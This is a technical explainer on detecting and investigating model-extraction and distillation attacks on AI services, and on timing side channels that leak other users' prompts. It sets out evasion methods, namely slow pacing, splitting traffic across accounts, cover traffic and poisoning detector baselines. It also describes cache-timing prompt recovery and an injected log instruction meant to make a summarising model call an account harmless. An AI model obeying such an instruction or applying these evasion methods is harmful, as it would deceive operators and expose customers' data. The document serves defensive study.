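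Khilar added simulated pools of accounts to three hours of the year-long log that Nixon and colleagues published. Khilar then gave the method a fifth of a pool's accounts and tested whether it ranked the rest above unrelated accounts. For four kinds of pool, it ranked a random pool account above a random unrelated account 94–100% of the time, using 20 minutes of data. Finding a pool without any known members was much harder, and the search missed the simulated rotating pool in all three hours. It found two groups of real accounts, one of 46 and one of 56, with almost identical request counts, but it found the second only when Khilar reran it on the busier accounts. The log doesn't show who controlled either group, or whether they were doing anything wrong.

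Slow responses interfered with detection. When a server is busy, all its answers take longer, so unrelated accounts seem to be active together. In one live run, the time taken per byte of output had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the load. This made a group of accounts with independently timed requests look coordinated. The effect disappeared when Khilar counted only the starts of requests, which don't depend on how long the answers take.

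Timing also doesn't show why accounts share a controller. A company that spread its work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign. If ten such companies are active for every campaign, about 9% of the groups found by a blind search will be real campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends starting from a few accounts that another detector has already identified.

An operator can also create delays on purpose. In another test, Khilar held back the end of about half the answers, chosen at random, by 150 milliseconds. If one worker controls two accounts, a late answer on the first also delays the worker's next request on the second. The test linked most of the pools that switched accounts after each request, and harmless users' accounts produced no strong false links. But an attacker who waited a random time of up to two seconds between requests could hide the link from a 36-minute test. This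 is the study's clearest use of latency for detection, and it relies on the operator's added delay, so it can work even if the attack itself slows nothing down.

### Detectors that read the queries

Much more evidence has been published on detectors that examine what customers send. An early example, *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), estimates how much of a model a customer could reconstruct from the answers received so far. It can also do this for a group of customers who might be working together.

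PRADA (2019) measures how far each new query in a stream is from the nearest earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a normal distribution in ordinary traffic, but artificially generated images tend to disturb that pattern. SEAT (2021) counts pairs of unusually similar images within an account. In their original tests on images, PRADA detected every attack with at most 0.6% false positives, and SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts.

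Neither PRADA nor SEAT works on language model prompts without changes. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong applied the original versions of both to text, and both did about as well as guessing. PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless streams and 49.0% of attack streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless accounts and 15.0% of attackers.

Later detectors compare batches of queries with normal queries. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) kept each user's latest 100 images and compared their distribution with that of the training data. They deliberately ignored single odd images, since harmless users send those too and one image reveals little about the model.

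#### Model inversion

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2023) built PrivMon, a detector for attacks on image models that return only labels. It uses a small neural network to turn each new image into a list of features, then finds the two most similar images among the last 5,000 queries from all users. If their average distance from the new image is below a threshold, PrivMon treats the query as part of an attack and can block it.

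The team tested PrivMon against BREP-MI, the label-only inversion attack, on two collections of celebrity faces. PrivMon rated a random attack query as more suspicious than a random harmless one 93% of the time on one, but only 70% on the other. Blacklight, a detector that compares pixels, scored 53% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Comparing pixels fails because BREP-MI uses an image generator.

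Blocking was more effective than these scores suggest. Reconstruction succeeded for 89% of targets on the first collection without PrivMon and for 12% with it. On the second, the success rate fell from 65% to 10%. PrivMon mistakenly blocked at most 0.1% of harmless queries. The attack needs about 55,000 queries per target, but PrivMon detected it after at most two because the attack starts with very similar images. Blacklight reduced the success rate at least as much for the same reason. However, the test assumed that the attacker gives up once the service refuses to answer, so it is weaker evidence about attackers who change the early queries and try again.

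#### Copying an image classifier

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes D-ADD, a system that checks each account separately. It groups an account's recent images by the class the model assigned. For each class, it compares the average and spread of the images' features with those of the training images. It then adds up the differences, giving more weight to classes with more queries, and returns random labels when the total is too high.

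In four of five tests, a window of 8 to 32 images was enough to separate attack queries from harmless ones almost perfectly. The hardest test used images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to copy a model trained on the closely related CIFAR-100. Even with a window of 256 images, a threshold that accepted 95% of harmless queries also let through 11% of attack queries. At the same setting, PRADA let through about 95% of attack queries in three of the tests, which is no better than chance.

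D-ADD works only if harmless customers' images resemble the training data more closely than an attacker's do. The results support this assumption for small image collections, but it is much less safe for a language model, whose customers ask about almost anything. It fails completely if the attacker replays real customers' requests.

#### Copying a language model

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector, published in June 2026, was designed for language model traffic. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares a window of 1,500 prompts with past harmless traffic. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

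MMD² = average similarity within window A + average similarity within window B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both windows contain the same mix of prompts, the result is close to zero. If one contains many prompts on an unusual subject or in a shared template, prompts in different windows are less alike than those in the same window, and the result rises. The detector averages the result over 20 random windows of past harmless prompts. To set the threshold, the team compared 1,000 pairs of harmless windows and chose the value that 95% of the results stayed below, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

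They tested it on 14 attacker–normal pairs, each combining the queries from one attack with a collection of ordinary ones. The attacks included Model Leeching's templated questions, medical questions and text drawn from Wikipedia. For each pair, they made windows with different shares of attack traffic and repeated the whole test three times. They also adapted older methods to use the same windows and text representation:

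| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the prompts lie from the centre of normal traffic, detected more attacks at the 5% share. But it also flagged one harmless window in seven, so most of its alarms would be false on a service that is rarely attacked.

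The false positive rate was 0.3%, rather than the 5% the threshold should let through, because the team set the threshold using single comparisons but tested new windows using an average of 20, which varies less. When they tested new windows with a single comparison instead, 5.3% of harmless windows raised an alarm.

The detector needed large windows. In a separate test on five of the pairs, it caught a 10% attack share 93.6% of the time with 1,500 prompts per window, but only 4.8% of the time with 100. An operator also has to choose whose prompts go into the window. At the example provider, Alibaba's peak of 35 requests a second would be about 1.4% of all traffic, well below the lowest share the team tested. The detector would be more likely to catch the attack if the window held prompts from only one busy account or a group of related accounts.

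The harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to set the threshold, so the test did not include changes in traffic over time. Khilar's query study tried the same method on real weekly traffic, with thresholds updated from earlier weeks, and got a false positive rate of 11.6% against a target of 1%. The detector caught 60% of simulated campaigns that sent generated maths questions from 50 accounts, and 32% of those that asked for code. The very low false positive rate in the original test is therefore unlikely to hold on a live service without frequent recalibration, and may not hold even with it.

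Khilar's own best detector looks for accounts whose subjects differ from normal traffic in the same direction, even slightly. Khilar froze the design and tested it on 17 later weeks that hadn't been used to develop it. It caught the maths campaigns in every week, with false alarms in 1.9% of cases. It also flagged harmless customers every time they ran a standard maths test from ten accounts, because it detects any coordinated change of subject, whatever its purpose. Attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. At shares of 2.5% or below, which are more realistic for a large service, none of Khilar's detectors could detect attacks usefully while keeping false alarms low.

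### Slow pacing, many accounts and cover traffic

An attacker who knows about these detectors can send requests more slowly, split them across accounts or mix them with harmless ones. Each method hides some signals better than others.

Slow pacing works best against latency. On a service with spare capacity, halving the attacker's request rate roughly halves the slowdown. But it more than doubles the time needed to detect it. Khilar's query study gives the average number of windows that the best possible sequential test needs:

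windows needed ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and D measures how much attack windows differ from harmless ones. If the scores are normally distributed and an attack shifts their mean by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. With α at 1%, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 9 windows, and detecting a shift a tenth as large takes about 921.

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours at full speed and shifts hourly latency by one standard deviation. The operator can detect it after about 9 hours. At a twentieth of that speed, the attack takes 2,000 hours, but detecting it takes nearly 3,700. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would take even longer, because it subtracts more each hour than such a small shift adds.

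Hourly request counts fall in the same way, but each account's running total does not. A detector that waits for an account's next 64 queries works equally well whether they arrive in a minute or a month. PrivMon is more vulnerable because all customers share its window of 5,000 queries. On the team's test machine, which could process about 546,000 face images a day, the window covers 13 minutes. Ko and colleagues calculate that an attacker who sent one query per window would need almost 514 days to reconstruct one face. A service with ten times the traffic would fill each window ten times as fast, shortening the attack to about 51 days.

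An attacker who starts slowly can also corrupt the data that defines normal traffic for the detector. When Liu, Guo and Dong put attack prompts into 1% of the harmless reference data, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share, because these now matched the reference. Khilar tested a campaign that grew gradually during the weeks used to set the thresholds, and the best detector's success rate dropped from 98% to 32%. Keeping an older, reviewed reference helps, as it does for the latency model.

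Dividing the work among many accounts doesn't change the total load, so the whole service slows by the same amount. Dividing it mainly defeats measures tied to single accounts. In Khilar's tests, per-account monitors caught at most 1% of campaigns spread over 50 accounts. D-ADD would have the same problem if each account stopped before filling its window of 64 images.

When an attacker's workers share accounts, they leave the turn-taking pattern used for detection in Khilar's timing study. Adding random waits of up to 30 seconds didn't hide accounts that took turns in a fixed order, and it cut the attacker's speed by about half if the number of workers stayed the same. Giving each worker its own account did hide the accounts, and it barely slowed the attacker when rate limits were loose. When limits were tight and the attacker could run only eight workers, it reduced the speed to 55–61% of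 that reached by taking turns.

If an attacker adds cover traffic, with one harmless prompt for every useful one, the number of requests doubles and any slowdown grows, but the prompts as a whole look more ordinary. In Khilar's final test, this padding reduced an earlier detector's success from 86% to zero. The best detector still caught 57% of padded campaigns when Khilar tested samples of the accounts, and 96% when the windows contained every sufficiently active account for the week.

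Padding also wastes queries. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each kind of campaign and measured its improvement on school maths problems. Padding half the queries reduced the improvement by 24% to 48%. Campaigns that evaded every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. These figures come from one small model and one subject, so the loss could be quite different for other models or subjects. Liu, Guo and Dong found a similar trade-off when copying a model that classifies film reviews. Selecting less conspicuous queries reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

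An attacker who forwards real customers' prompts avoids this problem, because those prompts are both useful and ordinary. If the forwarded traffic has the same statistical pattern as normal traffic, no test of the queries can tell them apart. Khilar didn't simulate such a campaign and notes that real campaigns may still differ from normal traffic, for example by mixing several people's conversations in one account.

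### A replay test

An operator can find out whether latency helps detect attacks on their service by replaying simulated attacks. Query content and request counts are easy to test, because the operator can insert attack requests into an old log. Latency is harder to test this way. The added requests would have slowed the others by an amount that can't be determined from the log, so the operator has to replay the combined traffic on a separate copy of the service with the same hardware, software and settings.

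The replay should keep the original arrival times, prompts and answer lengths. Random filler text would change which prompts share a cached opening and how many guessed tokens the main model accepts. If privacy rules forbid reusing customers' prompts, the operator can write substitutes with the same lengths and shared openings, but the results for speculative decoding will be less reliable.

The test could then run as follows:

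1. Divide the log by date. Use the early weeks to fit the latency model and set the thresholds, and keep the later weeks unseen until the design is final.
2. Prepare several attacks, such as templated questions, requests for long reasoning and forwarded customer prompts. For an image classifier, use an inversion attack.
3. Replay the later weeks without an attack, then with attacks making up 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of requests. Repeat with one account and with hundreds, at full speed and slowly, and with and without cover traffic.
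4. Replace each attack with the same number of harmless requests of the same lengths, such as a customer's document-processing job.
5. Score latency, counts and query content separately, then in every combination, with the same overall false positive rate each time.
6. Record how many attacks each version detects, how many queries the attacker has sent by the first alarm, and what the precision would be if attackers were as rare as they are on the real service.

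The fourth step checks whether latency can distinguish an attack from ordinary work. If the harmless requests cause the same slowdown, the alarm is detecting load rather than an attack. Counts should get the same check.

Combining detectors can raise the false positive rate. If each of three detectors flags 1% of harmless accounts, an alarm that goes off when any of them fires could flag up to 3%. It would seem to detect more attacks partly because it raises more alarms overall. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than you would expect from multiplying their rates, since a large batch job can trigger all three. The operator should measure the combined alarm's false positive rate on harmless weeks and adjust the thresholds until it matches that of the other alarms being compared. The most useful comparison is between an alarm that uses counts and content and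 one that also uses latency. Latency helps detection only if adding it catches more attacks or catches them sooner.

The operator also needs enough independent data to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests. Windows from the same week often share the same unusual events, so they don't all count as independent. Khilar points out that if 960 harmless windows without a false alarm come from only 24 weeks, the safe limit on the rate is about 12%, rather than the 0.3% that 960 independent windows would give.

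Writing down the expected results before each run is also worthwhile, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Khilar did this throughout the query study, and 74 of the 184 predictions were wrong.

One more run should send the attack directly to the model, bypassing the request log. Latency has the best chance of improving detection in this run, so if it doesn't help here, it probably won't help in the others.

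## Investigating an alarm

When a metric crosses its threshold and sets off an alarm, the operator has to find out why. It makes sense to check the hardware and software first, because these checks are quick and don't require anyone to read a customer's prompts. CoSAI similarly recommends confirming that the unusual behaviour is a security incident before estimating the damage and setting a priority.

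### Finding the source

The operator should first stop the automatic deletion of old logs, then work through four checks:

1. Look at the canary requests and recent deployments. If canaries wait longer in the queue but take the usual time to process, the cause is load. If processing takes longer, suspect the hardware or a new software version, and undo any deployment that coincides with the slowdown. On a batched service, load slows processing too, so compare the canaries with earlier ones at similar load. If they are as fast as ever, the cause probably lies in particular requests.
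2. Find out who is slow. If everyone is, the cause is something they all share, such as load. If a group is slow, look for a machine, model version or network route that its members have in common. If one account is slow, its own requests have probably changed, for instance by no longer matching the prefix cache. An attacker's account need not be slower than anyone else's.
3. Attribute the load by recalculating the latency without each account's requests. If one account explains the rise, examine its traffic. If none does, group the accounts that share payment details or a prompt template and try again. If the hardware did more work than the logged requests can explain, somebody may be bypassing the log, and the operator should treat this as a possible break-in.
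4. Compare token counts, prompt similarity and links between accounts with their history. An established customer sending more of its usual requests probably just has more work, and a phone call can confirm it. A new template from new or linked accounts is a reason to read some prompts.

Prompts can contain trade secrets and personal data. CoSAI recommends privacy controls for logged prompts but doesn't specify them. For example, software could mask names and numbers, and two named employees could read a random sample while the system records what they open. The sample can be small, because if all of 50 randomly chosen prompts fit one template, probably no more than about 6% of the account's prompts depart from it. The employees should also read the account's earliest prompts, since attackers often test many wordings before a long run.

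An attacker's account may contain the conversations of innocent people, as with the customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude. A language model could summarise the prompts so that employees see fewer of them. CoSAI suggests using AI in this way but warns that attackers can also target the analysis tools. For example, a logged prompt might include an instruction to describe the account as harmless. The summarising model should therefore run in isolation, and a person should check some of its summaries.

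### Evidence, containment and loss

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an incident, because resetting a session or purging a conversation can destroy evidence. The copies should include the raw answers as well as the prompts, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The operator also needs the system instructions, the model's version and settings, and a record of who has handled the files. For a latency alarm, the canary results and the latency model's predictions are also worth saving, because retraining that model later would change its predictions.

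The first containment measure should be easy to reverse, such as a lower rate limit for the suspected accounts. The operator can then switch off features that help the attack, such as access to token scores, and suspend the accounts if the evidence supports it. Taking the whole model offline would usually hurt customers more than the slowdown does. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an engineer carries out containment under the authority of an incident commander, after consulting legal staff. The operator should also keep the suspicious traffic out of the data used to define normal latency and prompts.

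How to estimate the loss depends on the attack:

- For a substitute model, count the answers that the attacker received. The operator has the same prompts and answers, so it can train a small model on them and measure how closely the copy matches the original.
- For recovery of the last layer, count the complete lists of token scores. With fewer lists than the model's hidden dimension, the attacker can't have recovered the layer by the method described earlier.
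- For training data extraction, search the answers for passages of 50 or more tokens that also occur in the training data.
- For model inversion, find out which person or class the queries targeted and look at the last images. If the confidence score was still low, the attack had probably not succeeded yet.

If the attacker obtained personal data, the operator may have to notify a regulator. CoSAI lists several laws with strict deadlines, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and advises operators to ask a lawyer which ones apply.

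### A worked case

Suppose a software company runs its own language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about insurance documents, on one machine that handles one request at a time. The machine can handle 2 requests a second and normally gets 1.2, so the mean response time is 1.25 seconds. At 10:00 on a Monday, an alarm goes off because the mean has been 4.5 seconds since 08:00.

The canaries still take 0.5 seconds to process, but they now wait about 4 seconds in the queue instead of 0.75. Slower hardware is an unlikely cause, since the processing time hasn't changed and the last deployment was nine days ago. Mean latency alone could not have ruled it out, because it would have risen to about 4.5 seconds without any extra traffic if the machine had taken 0.7 seconds per request instead of 0.5.

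Responses are slow for all customers. The log shows 1.78 requests a second, of which one account sends 0.58, or about 2,080 an hour. Without that account's requests, the queueing formula gives a latency of 1.25 seconds again, so the account explains the whole slowdown. Its prompts use the same template with a different document each time, and the answers are short.

An attacker collecting 100,000 answers over two days would produce these figures, but so would an insurer extracting dates from 100,000 claims. The company has to look at other evidence to tell them apart:

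| Evidence | Extraction attempt | Insurer's batch job |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 4.5 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Extra load | 0.58 requests a second | 0.58 requests a second |
| Form of the requests | one template, short answers | one template, short answers |
| Documents | a public collection covering every type of policy | the insurer's own letters, nearly all about car accidents |
| Earliest prompts | 200 versions of the template, some asking for the model's reasoning | 15 versions, differing only in the date format |
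| Account | three weeks old; shares a payment card with two accounts in other companies' names | four years old, with a named contact |
| After a rate limit | the two linked accounts continue from the next document | an employee asks why the job has slowed down |

The first three rows are useless for this purpose. The next three are suggestive, but each can have an innocent explanation. For example, a customer may test the model on public documents before trusting it with private ones, and subsidiaries of one company may share a payment card.

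The last row is the most informative. At 16:00, after copying the logs, the company limits the account to one request every ten seconds. The mean response time falls to about 1.4 seconds, as it would for either customer. An hour later, the linked accounts start sending the same template, beginning with the next document in the public collection, and together they restore the original request rate. This is strong evidence that one program controls all three accounts and that its owner is evading the limit.

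The company suspends the accounts at 17:30. By then the accounts have received about 18,000 answers, 18% of the planned total. The loss could be more or less than 18% of the model's value, depending on how quickly a copy improves with more examples. To estimate the loss, the company trains a small model on those answers.

The company could reasonably conclude that somebody systematically collected answers through linked accounts, probably to train a copy. That is enough to close the accounts but not to name a competitor, because the log doesn't show who was behind them or what they did with the answers. If the evidence had matched the right-hand column, the company could have offered the insurer an overnight slot and recorded the job so that a repeat wouldn't cause another investigation.

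A customer evaluating the model would be harder to distinguish from an attacker, because evaluations also use public documents and cover many subjects. Khilar's best detector flagged a standard maths test every time for a similar reason. But public test collections are often split into a large training set and a smaller test set, and an evaluator usually needs only the test set. Evaluators also tend to resend the same questions after each new release, while an attacker gains little from repeats. If the customer says it is running an evaluation, the company can ask for the name of the test and check the prompts against it.

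Some customers may even have permission to train on the answers, so the contract is worth checking before anyone makes an accusation.

### What large providers do

Large providers try to prevent extraction as well as detect it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90–99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning records between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

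Claude works through a problem before answering, and the service returns an encrypted record of this reasoning to the customer. The customer sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that attackers could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning. The service now checks that the system instructions, tools and earlier messages are unchanged, and returns an error if they aren't. On several models, only the account that created the record, or a linked account, can use it, which makes it harder for an attacker to move stolen records to a new account after a ban.

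The 90–99% figure refers to Claude's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. They can still train on ordinary answers, so their copies have probably not become 10 to 100 times worse. The estimate also excludes any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, but doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

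An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much a model's reasoning helps someone copy it. OpenAI trained two copies of the same small model on a larger model's programming and defensive security work. The first copy's training data included the larger model's exact reasoning, while the second's contained only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only at the highest computing budget tested, and the second copy did better at lower budgets. Hiding the reasoning may therefore delay a well-funded copier without stopping them.

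OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports how often automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, the attacks worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. In a second test, of attempts to recover the reasoning for the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the measurements, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

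These results come from tests and are weak evidence of how much real attackers obtain. But a model that reliably withholds its reasoning is protected even from attackers that no detector has noticed. OpenAI still relies on detection, and OKDiario reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The Tribune reports that in the July campaign, OpenAI combined bans and restrictions with tighter controls on sign-ups and wider monitoring for related networks.

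The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions in their September 2026 advisory. The first is to detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, partly through the usage and throughput signals described earlier. The second is to subtly alter responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, to make them less useful as training data. The third is for model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share intelligence about campaigns spread across them.

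A weakness of altering responses is that the company receiving them may notice. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of evaluating the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A company that notices can discard the altered answers or move to another account, and it also learns that the provider suspects it.

### Whether providers use latency

Response time is not among the signals in the advisory's three recommendations, nor among the defences that Anthropic and OpenAI list. Throughput comes closest, but it measures how much an account uses the service, not how quickly the service answers. When Anthropic used timing to help confirm that MiniMax was behind one of the February campaigns, it compared the dates of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. The companies may still look at latency, since they have good reason to keep some methods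 secret, but these accounts of real campaigns offer no visible support for CoSAI's suggestion.

Some of the defences themselves slow responses. Customers can arrange for a second Claude model to answer when the first declines a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that if the first model declines before producing any output, the wait for the first piece of the answer includes the declined attempt. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model, which removes the extra wait. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's checks hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning, which would presumably leave a gap between tokens.

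On a service with such defences, slow first tokens could be associated with extraction, because the classifier declines requests that look like extraction. But the operator would learn nothing new from the delay, since the log already records each refusal and its category. An investigator should check the log for refusals before treating a slow account as suspicious.

### Costs to legitimate customers

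Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, The Straits Times reports. If this is a share of requests, the classifier could wrongly block nearly 1,000 of every million harmless ones. Some customers would probably be blocked far more often than others. *Refusals and fallback* says that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category for requests that might help develop competing models. Another category covers prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning. Developers often do this for ordinary purposes, for example by including a "reasoning" field in the answer format.

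Clubic reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when the customer receives no output. According to the documentation, the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards and applies to three categories in which Anthropic measures few false positives. These include both categories described above. A developer whose long prompt is wrongly blocked under one of these categories pays for the input and receives no output. The request also counts towards the developer's rate limit.

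The checks on reasoning records affect even customers who have never triggered a classifier. Developers may have to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. *Preserved thinking* says they can instead let the service drop the affected reasoning, but warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens. Anthropic first applied the checks to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and applies them to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The service can respond faster to customers who leave the conversation unchanged, because it can reuse cached prompts more often.

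Anthropic also bears some of the cost. The Tribune says the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. A small operator may be less able to afford losing even one large customer by mistake. At the 8% precision in the earlier example, banning every flagged account would cut off about eleven harmless customers for each attacker.

The harm from a wrong accusation depends on the countermeasure. A rate limit delays the insurer's job by a few hours or days. A ban stops the job, but the insurer knows about the ban and can appeal. If the operator secretly alters the answers, the insurer may enter wrong dates in thousands of claims and discover the errors only when customers complain. Secretly altering answers is therefore a poor choice unless the evidence is already strong.

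Public accusations also need careful wording. A commentary by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but that treating every such breach as theft would stretch the word too far. It considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law. Using false identities or otherwise getting around access limits is the more serious legal issue and could support a civil or criminal claim. In the worked case, the company would therefore have a stronger complaint about the accounts in other companies' names than about the 18,000 answers.

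## What attackers learn by timing responses

An attacker who uses response times as a side channel compares them with the times for inputs they already understand. The published attacks target different secrets and need different kinds of access:

| Secret | What the attacker measures | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model's layers and their settings | the time each processor instruction takes | control of the computer's operating system |
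| Whether another customer sent a certain text, or the text itself | time to first token, or the order of replies | an ordinary account on a service that shares its prefix cache |
| The topic, language or wording of somebody's conversation | gaps between encrypted packets, or their sizes | a position on the network between the customer and the service |
| Text that a service stores to speed up its answers | how many tokens arrive together | an ordinary account |

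### Model structure

Some companies run their models on computers they don't trust, such as rented servers or customers' devices. Intel SGX, a feature of some processors, can protect a model there by running it in an enclave, a part of memory that even the operating system can't read. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues recovered the structure of such models without reading the enclave's memory.

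The operating system can still interrupt the protected program. The attack uses this to interrupt it after roughly every instruction and record how long each one took. A single time reveals almost nothing, because most instructions take about the same few processor cycles. But each type of layer calls different functions, which produce a recognizable pattern over a long series of times. The researchers' software first identifies the functions, then smaller blocks of code within them, and finally the layers that would have run that code. It averages several recordings to reduce noise.

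The team tested the attack on randomly generated models built with three software libraries. It recovered their structure with 97.3% accuracy for Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, it recovered the number of layers, their types and several of their settings from the functions alone with 99.2% accuracy. The attacker has to know which version of the library the model uses. The attack doesn't recover the model's weights, but knowing the structure makes it easier to steal them or to design inputs that fool the model.

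An ordinary customer of an AI service can't do this, because they get at most one timing measurement per output token. The result should concern companies that put their models on other people's hardware.

Customers can sometimes learn about a model's structure from its response times. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts a text into numbers that represent its meaning. It responded faster when a text had the same opening as an earlier one, even if the endings differed. In an encoder, the results for each token depend on the whole text, so results stored from the earlier text would be useless once the ending changed. The speed-up therefore suggests that the model is a decoder, in which the results for each token depend only on the text up to that point. OpenAI had not published this. The team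 also checked that a new ending changed the numbers returned, which ruled out a cache of finished answers.

### Other customers' prompts

If customers share a prefix cache, an attacker who sends a text for the first time and quickly gets the first token back can conclude that another customer recently sent the same text. At the speed in the earlier worked example, 0.1 milliseconds per uncached token, prefill for a 5,000-token prompt takes 500 milliseconds if none of it is cached, but only 25 milliseconds if the first 4,750 tokens are.

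An attacker who gets a cache hit learns that a text they already have, such as a company's leaked instructions or a confidential document, is in use, but not who sent it. To read a text they don't have, the attacker needs to know or guess how it starts, then try possible next tokens until one extends the match. They add that token to the opening and repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding a ten-token ending this way takes at most 500,000 guesses, while guessing all ten tokens at once could take 50,000 to the power of ten.

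Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tested this kind of attack on open-source serving software. They detected whether a single token was in the cache with 99% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.3%. They used this to recover system prompts, the standing instructions that an application adds to every request, with 89.0% accuracy. Recovering each token took about 111 queries on average, so a 200-token system prompt would take around 22,000.

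The same team attacked semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question means nearly the same as an earlier one. They distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy in one attempt and 95.4% after five. A hit reveals roughly what another user asked, but not the exact words.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of the replies instead of their exact times. SGLang, an open-source serving program, gave priority to waiting requests with the longest cached match. If an attacker sends several guesses together, the reply to the correct one can arrive before the others, even if its match is only one token longer.

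Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% for recovering whole prompts, 98% for recovering the template when the attacker knows the user's input, and 99% for recovering the input when the attacker knows the template. These rates include prompts that the attack recovered only in part. In the whole-prompt tests, it fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or 81%. Those tests included 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, which contained typos and emojis, and the attack fully recovered only 56 of them.

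The number of guesses depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another test, the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt and needed 60 guesses to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. These counts exclude the filler requests that the attack uses to make changes in the order visible.

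A third attack, InputSnatch, also relies on knowing the template. Song and colleagues note that on vLLM it recovers blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker must guess a whole block correctly to get a hit. According to the summary in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026), InputSnatch estimated the length of the cached opening with 87.13% accuracy and recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical application. For legal questions, its success rate ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the type of question.

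The accuracy figures for the three attacks can't be compared directly, because some count single cache hits and others count tokens or whole prompts.

### Which services share their caches

Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. For each test, they collected 250 response times from possible cache hits and 250 from certain misses. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so nobody else could have sent it. For a possible hit, one account sent a prompt and then a second account sent another with the same first 95%. For a miss, the team sent an entirely new prompt. They mixed the two kinds in random order so that changes in load would affect both.

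They compared the two groups with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, the test calculates what share of each group had arrived by then, written F(t), and finds the largest gap:

D = the largest value of F(t) for possible hits − F(t) for misses

For example, if 70% of the possible hits but only 30% of the misses arrive within 300 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 40 percentage points. The test doesn't require response times to be normally distributed, which is useful because a few responses are usually very slow. The team required a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each group, that means a gap of about 27 points, or slightly more after correcting for repeated tests.

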